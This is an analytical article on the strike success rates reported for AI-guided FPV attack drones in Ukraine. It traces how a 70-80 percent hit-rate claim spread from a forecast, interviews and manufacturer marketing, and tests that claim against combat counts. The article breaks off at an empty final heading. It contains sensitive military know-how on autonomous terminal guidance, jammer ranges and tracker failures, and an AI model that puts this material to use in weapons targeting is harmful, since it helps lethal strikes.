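# Reported strike success rates of AI-guided FPV drones in Ukraine

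## How AI guidance helps a jammed drone reach its target

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera. The attack type carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it strikes. Both armies in the Russo-Ukrainian war rely on these drones and defend against them mainly by jamming, which is transmitting radio noise that cuts the link between drone and pilot. In response, Ukrainian companies have introduced terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers the drone through its final approach to a target the pilot has chosen. According to press and analyst reports since 2024, this software has raised the hit rate under jamming from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Whether software could produce that increase depends on why drones without it miss, and jamming is only one of the reasons.

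### Why attacks fail

FPV drones originated in drone racing. Euromaidan Press explains that the Mavic camera drone shows its user the ground from above on a monitor, while an FPV drone streams video to the pilot's goggles. The Mavic also steadies itself, whereas an FPV pilot has to control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, often in bad weather and within reach of enemy fire, so pilot error causes some of the misses.

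The most detailed public account of the other causes is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. She describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers cover roughly 200 to 300 metres around something valuable and disrupt drones on their final approach, while bigger stations disrupt links over much larger areas. The portable jammers once guarded only the most valuable equipment. By late 2024, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

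A drone can also lose its link without being jammed. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block the signal, and they block it sooner when the drone flies lower. An attack drone has to descend to hit its target, so the picture tends to break up just when the pilot needs it most.

Signal delay makes moving targets harder to hit. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, presumably in bad cases, because nobody could fly by hand for long with that much lag. In that time a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 22 to 33 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place it has already left. The angle of approach also matters. A pilot chasing a vehicle from behind has time to correct, but a head-on approach leaves very little, and a target crossing the drone's path forces the pilot to realign constantly.

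### A guided attack, step by step

The pilot flies the first part of the sortie by hand. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, displays the strength of any interference on the pilot's screen. If the link begins to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction, so the drone flies through the jammed zone instead of crashing. The pilot looks for a target after leaving the zone, helped by an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.

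The pilot then marks the target and the software begins to track it, a step called lock-on. From this point the software can complete the approach without a radio link. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the flight path, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank.

The TFL-1 module, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works in much the same way. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck and the software took over. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network (a program trained on example images) kept refining the truck's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a later test in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot locked on to a dilapidated car that an employee was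 driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The drone carried no explosive, and the company supplied both the test team and the car.

Combat footage shows the same sequence in rougher conditions. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The link drops several times early in the flight. After 56 seconds, the display prompts the pilot to confirm a target, and within another six seconds the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

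AI guidance is appealing largely because it can take over outside a portable jammer's range. The TFL-1 guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a Le Monde article cited by RBC-Ukraine, while a portable jammer reaches 200 to 300. A pilot who locks on at 450 metres therefore no longer needs the radio link when the drone comes within the jammer's range. But the pilot needs a working picture until then, and jammers along the route can prevent that. *Robot war is delayed*, a 2025 article by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko for the Ukrainian defence-news project Oboronka, quotes an operator who said that under jamming "you won't even be able to fly to the target". He uses guidance anyway because it helps behind hills and beyond the radio horizon, and he would hit much less without it. If his experience is typical, any improvement may come as much from overcoming terrain as from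 overcoming jamming, though manufacturers don't usually present it that way.

### Following pixels and recognising objects

After lock-on, guidance depends on finding the same target in each new frame of video. The simple method is to store the patch of pixels that the pilot marked and search the next frame for the closest match. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this kind of last-mile targeting to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

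This tracking works as long as the target keeps looking the same. When a truck drives into the shade of a treeline, its brightness drops, its edges soften and branches cut across its outline. The stored patch no longer fits, and the closest match in the frame may now be a bush. The software has no representation of a truck, so the drone flies at the bush. Something like this may have happened to a Russian Lancet-3, a larger winged attack drone, in footage from January 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then, at the last minute, diverting into a pile of debris.

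Object recognition uses a neural network that developers have trained on many images of vehicles and people. Because the software looks for a vehicle rather than a particular pattern of light and dark, it can stay locked on when the light changes or the vehicle is partly hidden. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, counts this among the biggest changes in his product. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters his system has been trained on objects such as cars and motorcycles. He said that if he marks the target imprecisely during the approach, the software moves the mark onto the vehicle.

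Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's combat footage comes from cheap analog cameras, and that software trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The pilot still has to make those distinctions before lock-on.

### What the manufacturers complained about

Terminal guidance has drawn blunt criticism from some drone makers, including Oleksii Babenko, head of Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers. Machine vision, the software that interprets camera images, "isn't developing as fast as we'd expected", he said in Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025). (The Institute for the Study of War dates the remark to summer 2024, but the article appeared in January 2025.) He said some firms had sent drones to the front with weak algorithms. He also said Russian jammers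 stood along the route rather than beside the target, so a pilot could lose the drone before seeing anything to lock on to. Vyriy was working on a cruise control and on a camera that could lock on from more than a kilometre away. Cruise control is at best a partial solution, because it keeps the drone in the air but the pilot needs the picture back to find a target.

Another manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the technology was still "raw". He said guidance worked normally on winged drones that fly long distances. On quadcopters, the usual FPV type, crews often could not bring the drone close enough to lock on, and the software handled moving targets poorly. He also said FPV cameras were too poor to recognise a target at 500 metres, which is a serious problem because pilots need to lock on from 400 or 500 metres to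 stay clear of a portable jammer. The Institute for the Study of War repeated his account in June 2025 when it concluded that neither side was yet using such drones at scale, so the two publications count as a single source on these points.

Targets that blend into the background are another difficulty. CSIS reports that AI software can recognize decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But Ihor Raikov, who commands a platoon in an anti-tank company of Ukraine's National Guard, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the Russians hide so well that only a person can identify and mark them. Raikov is probably the better source on conditions in spring 2025, because CSIS relied largely on interviews with officials and developers.

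Even after a successful approach, a drone may hit near the chosen point rather than on it. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the spot where it would do the most damage. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, lists the same weakness. A drone can hit a tank on its thickest armour and only disable it, or do even less damage.

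The developers of VGI-9 responded that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were building guidance systems, and that many had rushed unfinished products to the army, where soldiers watched them fail and dismissed the whole technology. The developers have a product to sell, but their point is fair. If the products differ this much, the failures of the worst and the successes of the best don't represent AI-guided drones in general.

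### What had improved by 2026

In September 2025 Babenko's company began fitting the TFL-1 to its ten-inch drone as standard. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, published by the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a price of $448 for the drone, with the guidance adding about 10 percent. Babenko now called such guidance "a truly effective strike tool". His endorsement carries less weight because he was selling it by then, but given his earlier doubts, he probably would not have put a useless module into his main product. Two months later Mex said he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away, apparently a tank, without the guidance on his drone. Industry figures told Reuters in the same report that the software often still needed improvement.

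Progress against moving targets is harder to judge. Manufacturers told CSIS in March 2025 that VGI-9 could strike vehicles travelling at 80 km/h, but the subheading of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) stated in September 2025 that AI drones could not hit moving trucks. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that a newer drone with The Fourth Law's guidance could lock on to a target moving at 80 km/h from up to 1,000 metres away. Three months later, NPR reported that the software takes over for the last 500 metres. Reporters have watched a drone lock on to a car on a dirt road, but the 1,000-metre range and the 80 km/h target speed are specifications.

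Adoption lagged behind the announcements. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most drones at the front would carry similar systems within six to nine months. Five months later, a representative of SkyFall, which makes the widely used Shrike FPV drone, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Vampire bomber drones to be entirely produced in Ukraine by year's end* (2026) that machine vision was "hardly being used at all". He also called the technology underrated, so he had no apparent motive to play down its use. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's drone, according to NPR.

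### The rival answer: fibre-optic drones

Many units had meanwhile solved the jamming problem with fibre-optic drones, which unwind a hair-thin glass fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam, and hills and the radio horizon no longer interrupt the link. The pilot also keeps a sharp picture with minimal delay all the way to the target, so the drone can aim for a chosen weak spot. The fibre therefore removes more causes of failure than terminal guidance does.

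Soviet anti-tank missiles already trailed guidance wires in the 1970s. In early 2023, a Ukrainian firm offered the army a fibre-optic drone, but the army declined. At the time, a Chinese spool with its transmission chip cost up to $2,500. Russia worked with Chinese suppliers and was using the drones effectively by the summer of 2024. Ukraine followed in early 2025, when a spool cost about $500.

The drawbacks of fibre-optic control come mostly from the spool. It weighs several kilograms, which leaves less room for explosives and makes the drone bigger, clumsier and easier to spot, and the fibre can snap. In most units the working range was 15 to 25 kilometres at the start of 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), though some crews flew much further. Fibre also raises the price. SkyFall's basic daytime Shrike costs about $300 and its best night version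 with fibre about $1,500, though the night camera accounts for part of the difference. Fibre prices then rose in 2026. In May, 404 Media (2026) quoted a Ukrainian soldier as saying that a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to about $2,500. Babenko's estimate, in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, was lower, at around $700 for 35 kilometres, still more than the price of a Starlink terminal. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's guidance module at $50 to $100.

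Babenko thinks the two methods complement each other, with fibre for shorter distances and guidance for long flights. The army has nonetheless leaned heavily towards the cable. The soldier in May thought fibre was already in decline because of its price, but Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth. These percentages measure the share of drones that fly on a cable, not how often drones hit, although they closely resemble the figures given for AI guidance.

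## Where the 70 to 80 percent figure comes from

### A forecast from July 2024

The first well-known version of the figure was a prediction. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, told Reuters that the hit rate of FPV drones was constantly falling. He said the rate was 30 to 50 percent for most units and could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots. He thought AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent. Hunder (2024) attributes all these numbers to Makarchuk in *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* and mentions no trial behind them.

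Makarchuk can't have had much combat evidence for his forecast. Hunder wrote that drone makers had only started developing lock-on, and that people had until then regarded AI drones as expensive and experimental. Makarchuk's baseline deserves more weight, because Ukrainian units were already using thousands of FPV drones a week and someone in his job would have heard how they were doing. Even so, he gave round ranges rather than a count, and he worked for an accelerator that exists to promote Ukrainian defence technology.

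The first retellings still presented the figure as a forecast. GZERO Media named Makarchuk and wrote that the hit rate "could improve" to 80 percent. Reuters then gave the same numbers as a prediction in a November 2024 report, but attributed them only to "a Ukrainian official". The Christian Science Monitor ran that report as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Anyone who read both the GZERO and Reuters reports could easily have counted two sources.

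The summary above the Monitor's article went further, saying that automated pilots had been far more likely to hit in early tests. The article describes no such tests. The closest it comes to a result is an account from Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software. NORDA had delivered more than 10,000 units to drone manufacturers, and Vovchuk said that three tanks were "definitely destroyed" and that there had been many strikes on logistics targets. He said jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation of a strike. This makes hit rates under jamming hard to measure, because if the pilot has lost the video feed by the moment of impact, someone else has to be watching, usually with a second drone.

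### How the forecast became a result

By then another outlet had already reported the improvement as fact. On 13 October 2024, DefenseMirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) reported that Ukrainian drones had raised their hit rate from 50 percent earlier that year to 80 percent. It attributed the increase to the Saker, a scout drone that recognises targets. This is an odd explanation, because the article says the Saker passes what it finds to a command post, which then chooses how to strike. The Saker may help find more targets, but it doesn't steer attack drones through jamming.

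Further down, DefenseMirror gives hit rates of less than 50 percent for good pilots, 10 percent for new recruits and 80 percent for "robot drones", and attributes them to "a new report". These are essentially Makarchuk's figures from three months earlier. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* describes a new report in partly identical words and names its author as the journalist David Kirichenko. He had spent weeks at the front and may have heard similar figures there, but Reuters is the likelier origin because all three numbers match.

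A year later, Kirichenko (2025) wrote on a US Army War College website that AI "has already boosted" the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. Makarchuk had given the same numbers as a prediction. Kirichenko names no unit or trial that produced the increase. The War College's name lends the claim some authority, although the page carries a disclaimer that the views are not the college's. He also quotes the head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics complaining, much as VGI-9's developers did, that weak products were reaching the front, which casts some doubt on an average of 80 percent.

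### What the CSIS interviewees agreed on

The comparison of 10–20 percent with 70–80 percent comes from Bondar's March 2025 report for CSIS. Her only stated basis for these estimates is that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. She cites no dataset and doesn't give the number of sorties, the period covered or a definition of a successful engagement.

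An estimate of this sort is some evidence, particularly if the soldiers among the interviewees had no product to sell. The interviewees' agreement would be fairly good evidence if each of them independently offered a figure of 70 or 80 percent, but much weaker if they confirmed a number that someone put to them, because 80 percent had been in the press for eight months. Bondar doesn't say which happened. She does not promote the technology, and later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

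Her interviewees also had limited experience with AI-guided drones. Bondar counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted in 2024, or half of one percent. She cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the real total might be much higher, and NORDA's deliveries alone suggest that it was. Still, reports of AI-guided drones in combat had only become common again the previous autumn, so most users could have had no more than a few months with them.

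In the same CSIS report, frontline operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent, the rate Makarchuk had given for most units. Perhaps jamming had become so much worse by early 2025 that only the best pilots still reached that rate, which would fit Makarchuk's remark that hit rates were falling. Or the operators may have counted failures that he left out, such as drones that never reached the target area.

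### Checking "three to four times"

Bondar says that guidance makes a strike "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only the upper end of her baseline. Going from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 4, but starting from 10 percent multiplies it by 7 to 8. The table below also includes the 15 percent her operators gave as the upper figure for ordinary missions and the 30 to 50 percent they gave for skilled pilots.

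| Hit rate without guidance | Multiplier if guidance gives 70 percent | Multiplier if guidance gives 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 8 |
| 15 percent | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 percent | 3.5 | 4 |
| 30 percent | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 1.6 |

For a skilled pilot, then, the same guided hit rate would mean an improvement of between 1.4 and 2.7 times, which is still useful but a much smaller claim.

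Bondar also writes that guided drones often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. If every drone has the same chance of hitting and one hit is enough, the average number of drones needed is one divided by the hit rate. A hit rate of 70 to 80 percent gives 1.25 to 1.4 drones, which matches "one or two". Eight or nine drones imply a baseline hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is near the bottom of her range, while her multiplier implies a baseline at the top. The mismatch doesn't refute her estimate, but it suggests that she assembled rounded impressions from several conversations rather than calculating both numbers from one set of records.

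Breaking Defense then combined the "three or four times" multiplier with Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and arrived at "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". Those figures don't produce a twelve-fold increase. If half of a fixed-size fleet hits three to four times as often and the other half doesn't change, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

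### The Fourth Law's numbers

The Fourth Law usually advertises its TFL-1 module with a multiplier rather than a hit rate, and the multiplier has changed. In July 2025 it was two to five times, at 10 to 20 percent extra cost, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). In September Azhnyuk told Litnarovych it was two to four times. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* includes the same statement.

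Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, his products had raised the rate at which drones hit their targets from 20 to 80 percent. These are a customer's results reported by the developer, and the article doesn't name the brigade or give the number of flights. With a baseline of 20 percent, the company's September claim of "two to four times" means anything from 40 to 80 percent. This brigade's result is at the top of that range, so presumably some other brigades did considerably worse.

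Reports sometimes omit the lower end of the company's range of two to four times. In 2026, Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* reported the company's claim that the TFL-1 makes a drone four times more likely to hit. DroneXL gave the full range in July 2026 and calculated that the TFL-1 would cut the cost of each successful strike by roughly 40 to 70 percent. The calculation is correct if its inputs are, but DroneXL warned that they were manufacturer's claims rather than independent test data.

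Two small counts for the TFL-1 module come from its users. Velhan relays both from the French newspaper Le Monde in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. One frontline unit hit the designated target with each of its first 10 launches, including targets where terrain blocked the radio signal. A pilot with the call sign Jazz then gave the Nemesis brigade's first combat results, saying that roughly half of the first 20 strikes had succeeded.

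Twenty strikes is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on the 80 percent figure. If the true hit rate were 80 percent, a crew would get 10 or fewer hits in 20 only about three times in a thousand, and at 70 percent about once in twenty. The crews were new to the module and may have improved with practice, and Velhan doesn't say what Jazz counted as a success. If the brigade's baseline was 20 percent, hitting half is still a good result and falls within the company's "two to four times". The perfect score in the trial suggests that the trial was easier than combat.

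More records should accumulate, because Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on equipment. According to Scroll.media, units get an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias, for a target destroyed with the guidance system. This encourages crews to use guidance, but also to credit it with hits that the pilot might have made anyway. Crews earn nothing for a miss, so successes are likely to be better documented than failures.

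### The Bumblebee pamphlet

The claim that the Bumblebee, another AI-guided attack drone, has an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate" comes from a sales pamphlet, according to C. J. Chivers's *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025). A venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, supplies the drone to selected Ukrainian units. A manufacturer's pamphlet also claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The manufacturer may therefore have had enough data to calculate a hit rate, but Chivers doesn't report how it did so.

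Serhii, a combat pilot in the National Guard's Khartia brigade, had tested 15 drones with terminal guidance from different manufacturers and thought the Bumblebee was the best. This makes the pamphlet weak evidence for the general claim. If the best of 15 products hits a little over 70 percent of the time by its maker's own account, the others probably don't average 70 to 80. The units that fly the Bumblebee are also among Ukraine's best managed, which should raise its hit rate regardless of its software.

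A captain in the same brigade and other technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figures, which put the success rate at 30 to 50 percent for skilled pilots and 70 to 80 percent for guided drones. The technicians may have been thinking of flights on which the radio link holds. If so, guidance would help when jamming cuts the pilot's link but would not otherwise improve on a good pilot.

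Within a week of the Times article, DroneXL (2026) said in its summary that Schmidt's operation had deployed drones "with over 70% autonomous hit rates". It attributed the figure to the pamphlet only further down.

### How many independent sources remain

Makarchuk, Bondar's interviewees, The Fourth Law and the Bumblebee pamphlet are the four original sources of the figure, but they are not entirely separate. Bondar interviewed Azhnyuk and other manufacturers for her CSIS report, so some of its estimate may be the developers' own opinion of their products. Everyone who spoke after July 2024 could also have read Makarchuk's forecast. There are probably only two or three independent sources, and among all the people behind the figure, only the soldiers Bondar interviewed had no product or programme to promote.

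The 70 to 80 percent figure was in print before many guided drones had flown in combat, and none of the four sources has published a count of sorties to support it. A small combat count from Nemesis came to about 50 percent. The four sources may still all have arrived at 70 to 80 percent because good guidance achieves roughly that rate.

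## How far the figures can be trusted

Counting real sorties would test whether AI guidance achieves a 70 to 80 percent success rate, but few people have published such counts, and those who have did not all count the same thing.

### What a hit rate measures

The most useful public count for ordinary FPV drones comes from Jakub Jajcay's *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its operations. In 43 percent of the team's sorties, the drone hit its intended target and detonated. Other ways of counting the same operations give quite different rates.

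| Measure | Rate for Jajcay's team |
|---|---|
| Drone hits the target, per sortie | about 53 percent |
| Drone hits the target and detonates, per sortie | 43 percent |
| Drone hits and detonates, per drone supplied | about 32 percent |
| Drone hits and detonates, per mission ordered | 20 to 30 percent |
| Drone does something no other weapon could have done, per mission | under 10 percent |

The first rate includes the roughly 10 percent of sorties in which the drone hit but the warhead failed. The third allows for the quarter of drones that could not take off because of a fault, and it is slightly too low because the team repaired some of them. The fourth includes missions that commanders ordered but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. The last is so low because most sorties attacked targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit.

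These distinctions are easy to miss. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* gives Jajcay's success rate as 20 to 30 percent. Comparing that with a developer's 80 percent would probably mean comparing a rate per mission ordered with a rate per drone launched.

A hit may also achieve little. Chivers describes an attack in April 2025 on a Russian armoured vehicle with a jammer and thick anti-drone protection. The vehicle kept driving after the first Bumblebee hit it, but the second immobilised it. Another Bumblebee exploded against the outer wall of a warehouse, and it was unclear whether anyone inside was harmed. All three drones hit their targets, so the hit rate is 100 percent, but they stopped one vehicle and may have led a Russian drone team to move.

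The success rate of guided drones also depends on whether attempts are counted from launch or from lock-on. A developer testing the software might reasonably count from lock-on, which excludes every drone that crashed or lost its video feed before then, while a brigade that pays for drones would count from launch. None of the people who gave the 70 to 80 percent figure specified which they meant.

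### How often ordinary drones hit

Robert Brovdi, who then commanded the drone regiment Madiar's Birds, put the success rate at 20 to 40 percent for both armies. According to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, he counted only cases in which the drone struck its target and someone recorded the impact. His regiment keeps its own records and can look up each crew's results for any month, so he is a better source than someone repeating an impression. However, he gave a range for many units rather than his regiment's own total.

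EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* relays a much bleaker figure from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, in which a frontline anti-drone unit said that 90 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones did not reach their targets. The unit was describing its own success in one area, around Bakhmut, so it had a strong incentive to give a high number. Still, its figure matches the 10 percent success rate that Makarchuk gave for new pilots, and the failure rate could well be that high on a stretch of front with many jammers.

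Ракурс's *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* (2026) gives a similar figure for long-range strikes on Russian territory. It summarises an Associated Press report in which analysts said that fewer than 10 percent of Ukrainian missiles and drones could get through Russian air defences. This estimate provides no baseline for FPV drones, which are different weapons.

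Jajcay's 43 percent is above Brovdi's range, and his team's choice of missions may explain why. The team turned down flights it expected to fail, and most of its targets had already been hit, so many were probably stationary. On the other hand, commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating. Jajcay doesn't publish the number of sorties, and his figure comes from only one team in one sector with heavy fighting.

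The CSIS baseline of 10 to 20 percent is therefore believable for new pilots or heavy jamming, but it looks low for Ukrainian FPV drones in general. The typical rate per sortie was more likely 20 to 40 percent. That higher baseline alone would cut the improvement from CSIS's "three to four times" to roughly two to four times, even if guided drones do hit 70 to 80 percent of the time.

### Whether guidance could close the gap

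Jajcay also recorded why sorties failed, which allows an estimate of how much guidance could add. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. Ukrainian jamming the team had not been warned about accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more. The total is about 37 percent.

The calculations from here on are not Jajcay's, and they assume that his categories don't overlap. Of every 100 sorties, 43 succeeded, 37 failed because of jamming or interference, and 20 failed for other reasons, including about 10 with dud warheads. If guidance had turned all 37 into successes, the success rate would have been 80 percent. That figure is too high, because a drone that survives jamming can still hit a tree or carry a dud warhead. If those 37 had succeeded at the same rate as the other 63, the overall rate would have been 43/63, or 68 percent.

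So a rate of around 70 or 80 percent is possible. But the calculation doesn't show that any unit achieved it, and it assumes that guidance prevents every loss to jamming. The operators' complaints about jamming along the route suggest that some drones lose their video before the pilot has anything to lock on to. Jajcay doesn't record how many of his team's drones were lost this way. If half of the 37 were, and the rest did as well as unjammed drones, the rate would be about 56 percent, close to the roughly 50 percent that the Nemesis pilot reported for his brigade's first 20 strikes.

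Even the two higher results would be only 1.6 to 1.9 times Jajcay's baseline. The rise from the CSIS baseline to the CSIS result requires jamming to cause a much larger share of the failures. If drones that guidance saves from jamming hit as often as unjammed ones, going from 20 to 70 percent requires jamming to bring down 71 percent of all sorties, and going from 10 to 80 percent requires 88 percent. If every saved drone hits, jamming needs to bring down only 50 to 70 percent. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article by the technology journalist David Hambling, reports that jamming brings down "at least half" of FPV drones. The CSIS comparison is therefore conceivable on a badly jammed stretch of front, particularly if guidance also corrects pilots' mistakes and gets drones behind hills, but it describes the average sortie poorly.

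### Whether the software deserves the credit

Even if a brigade's hit rate did rise from 20 to 80 percent after it received guided drones, the software might not have caused the whole increase. To find out, the brigade would have to fly guided and unguided drones in the same weeks, with the same crews and against similar targets, ideally assigning drones to missions at random. Nobody has published such a comparison.

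The choice of targets is a serious problem when comparing the hit rates of guided and human-piloted drones. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, whom Hambling calls Michael, had tested guidance "a couple of times" by about the end of 2024 and found the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. He thought it would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Crews that follow this advice will use guided drones against the easier targets and leave the camouflaged ones to human pilots, so the guided drones will have the better hit rate even if the software adds nothing.

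The bias can also run the other way. If commanders save guided drones for missions where everything else has failed, a simple comparison of success rates will understate what guidance adds. Before a crew tried a Bumblebee on the warehouse in Chivers's account, another pilot had attacked it twice with ordinary drones, and jamming had stopped both attacks. Serhii, the Khartia pilot, told Chivers that Bumblebee teams fly only important missions, mainly against artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines. Without records of which missions each type of drone flew, it's hard to know which bias is larger.

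Radios and pilots were improving over the same period. Jajcay saw digital video and frequency hopping, in which a radio keeps switching channels to avoid jamming, begin to appear on some FPV drones. Crews were also using a second drone to relay the signal. The Bumblebee also has frequency hopping, backup communications and camera-based navigation, so its success under jamming can't all be due to terminal guidance. Its developers also kept updating the software in response to pilots' reports, and a crew that talks regularly to the engineers probably gets more out of a drone than one that doesn't.

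Michael's main objection to the 80 percent hit rate that developers cited was that a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could match it. Like Khartia's technicians, he may have meant flights on which the radio link held, and Jajcay's numbers would support that claim. Of every 100 sorties, 63 escaped jamming and interference, and about 53 of those, or 84 percent, hit the target if duds count as hits. Michael and the developers could then both be right. FPV drones may hit about 80 percent of the time when the link isn't a problem, and guidance may restore that rate for drones that would otherwise miss because of a lost link.

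Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Bondar, explaining to the Kyiv Independent why she was suspicious of marketing, said, "War's also a business. You have to sell something." She wasn't retracting her own estimate, although it rests partly on interviews with sellers.

It is also unclear how far results from the first guided drones apply to the rest. According to the CSIS figures, AI-enhanced drones made up only about half a percent of the total in 2024. Chivers reports that by the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 50,000 of its guidance modules and another company, X-Drone, more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, some of them long-range. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, the two companies' deliveries would equal about 3 percent of a year's use. Other suppliers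 would raise the share, but Chivers also found that ordinary drones were still far more common. The early modules may have gone disproportionately to good units, as the Bumblebees did, so an average brigade might not get the same results.

### The case for believing the claim

The agreement among Bondar's interviewees is still some evidence that guidance works, because people with direct experience are unlikely to agree on 70 or 80 percent if it barely does. It is much weaker evidence against a true rate of 50 or 60 percent, because people who remember their successes better than their failures, or who count only attempts that reached lock-on, could easily overstate the rate by that much.

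Pilots also gave Chivers favourable accounts. Serhii said that at first only a professional could fly the Bumblebee, but "now it can fly with a newbie". If so, guidance may help beginners far more than experts, which would explain why some crews report a huge improvement while Michael saw little. Another pilot, Andrii, had flown more than 100 missions with X-Drone's software in 2025, but he flew medium-range drones, and the report gives no hit rate for them.

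Russian accounts are more persuasive because their sources had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian product. Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv reported that the Bumblebees flew smoothly through jamming and kept hitting their targets. A 49-page Russian analysis in May 2025 concluded that no effective countermeasures existed, though it also listed "childhood flaws" such as poor weatherproofing. These accounts are good evidence that the Bumblebee resists jamming, but they don't show how often it misses.

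Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, points out that Jajcay's tour ended in early 2025, before guidance spread widely among FPV drones. Jajcay's figures are therefore a baseline for ordinary drones and do not test guided ones. Axe argues that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. The evidence for this is mainly the growing number of AI-guided attacks, especially by larger winged drones on Russian supply convoys.

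Ukraine has also kept buying AI-guided drones. It ordered 3,000 with machine vision in November 2024, and by 2026 the government's online weapons marketplace listed 46 AI products, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The ministry now wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. Guidance is presumably of some use, since the army is short of money and keeps buying it, but even a modest benefit would justify the cost. At The Fourth Law's stated extra cost of 10 to 20 percent, a crew that hits 43 percent of the time recovers the price of the module once its rate reaches 47 to 52 percent. Ukraine would therefore probably keep buying whether the hit rate with guidance was 55 percent or 80 percent.

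### The official trials of 2026

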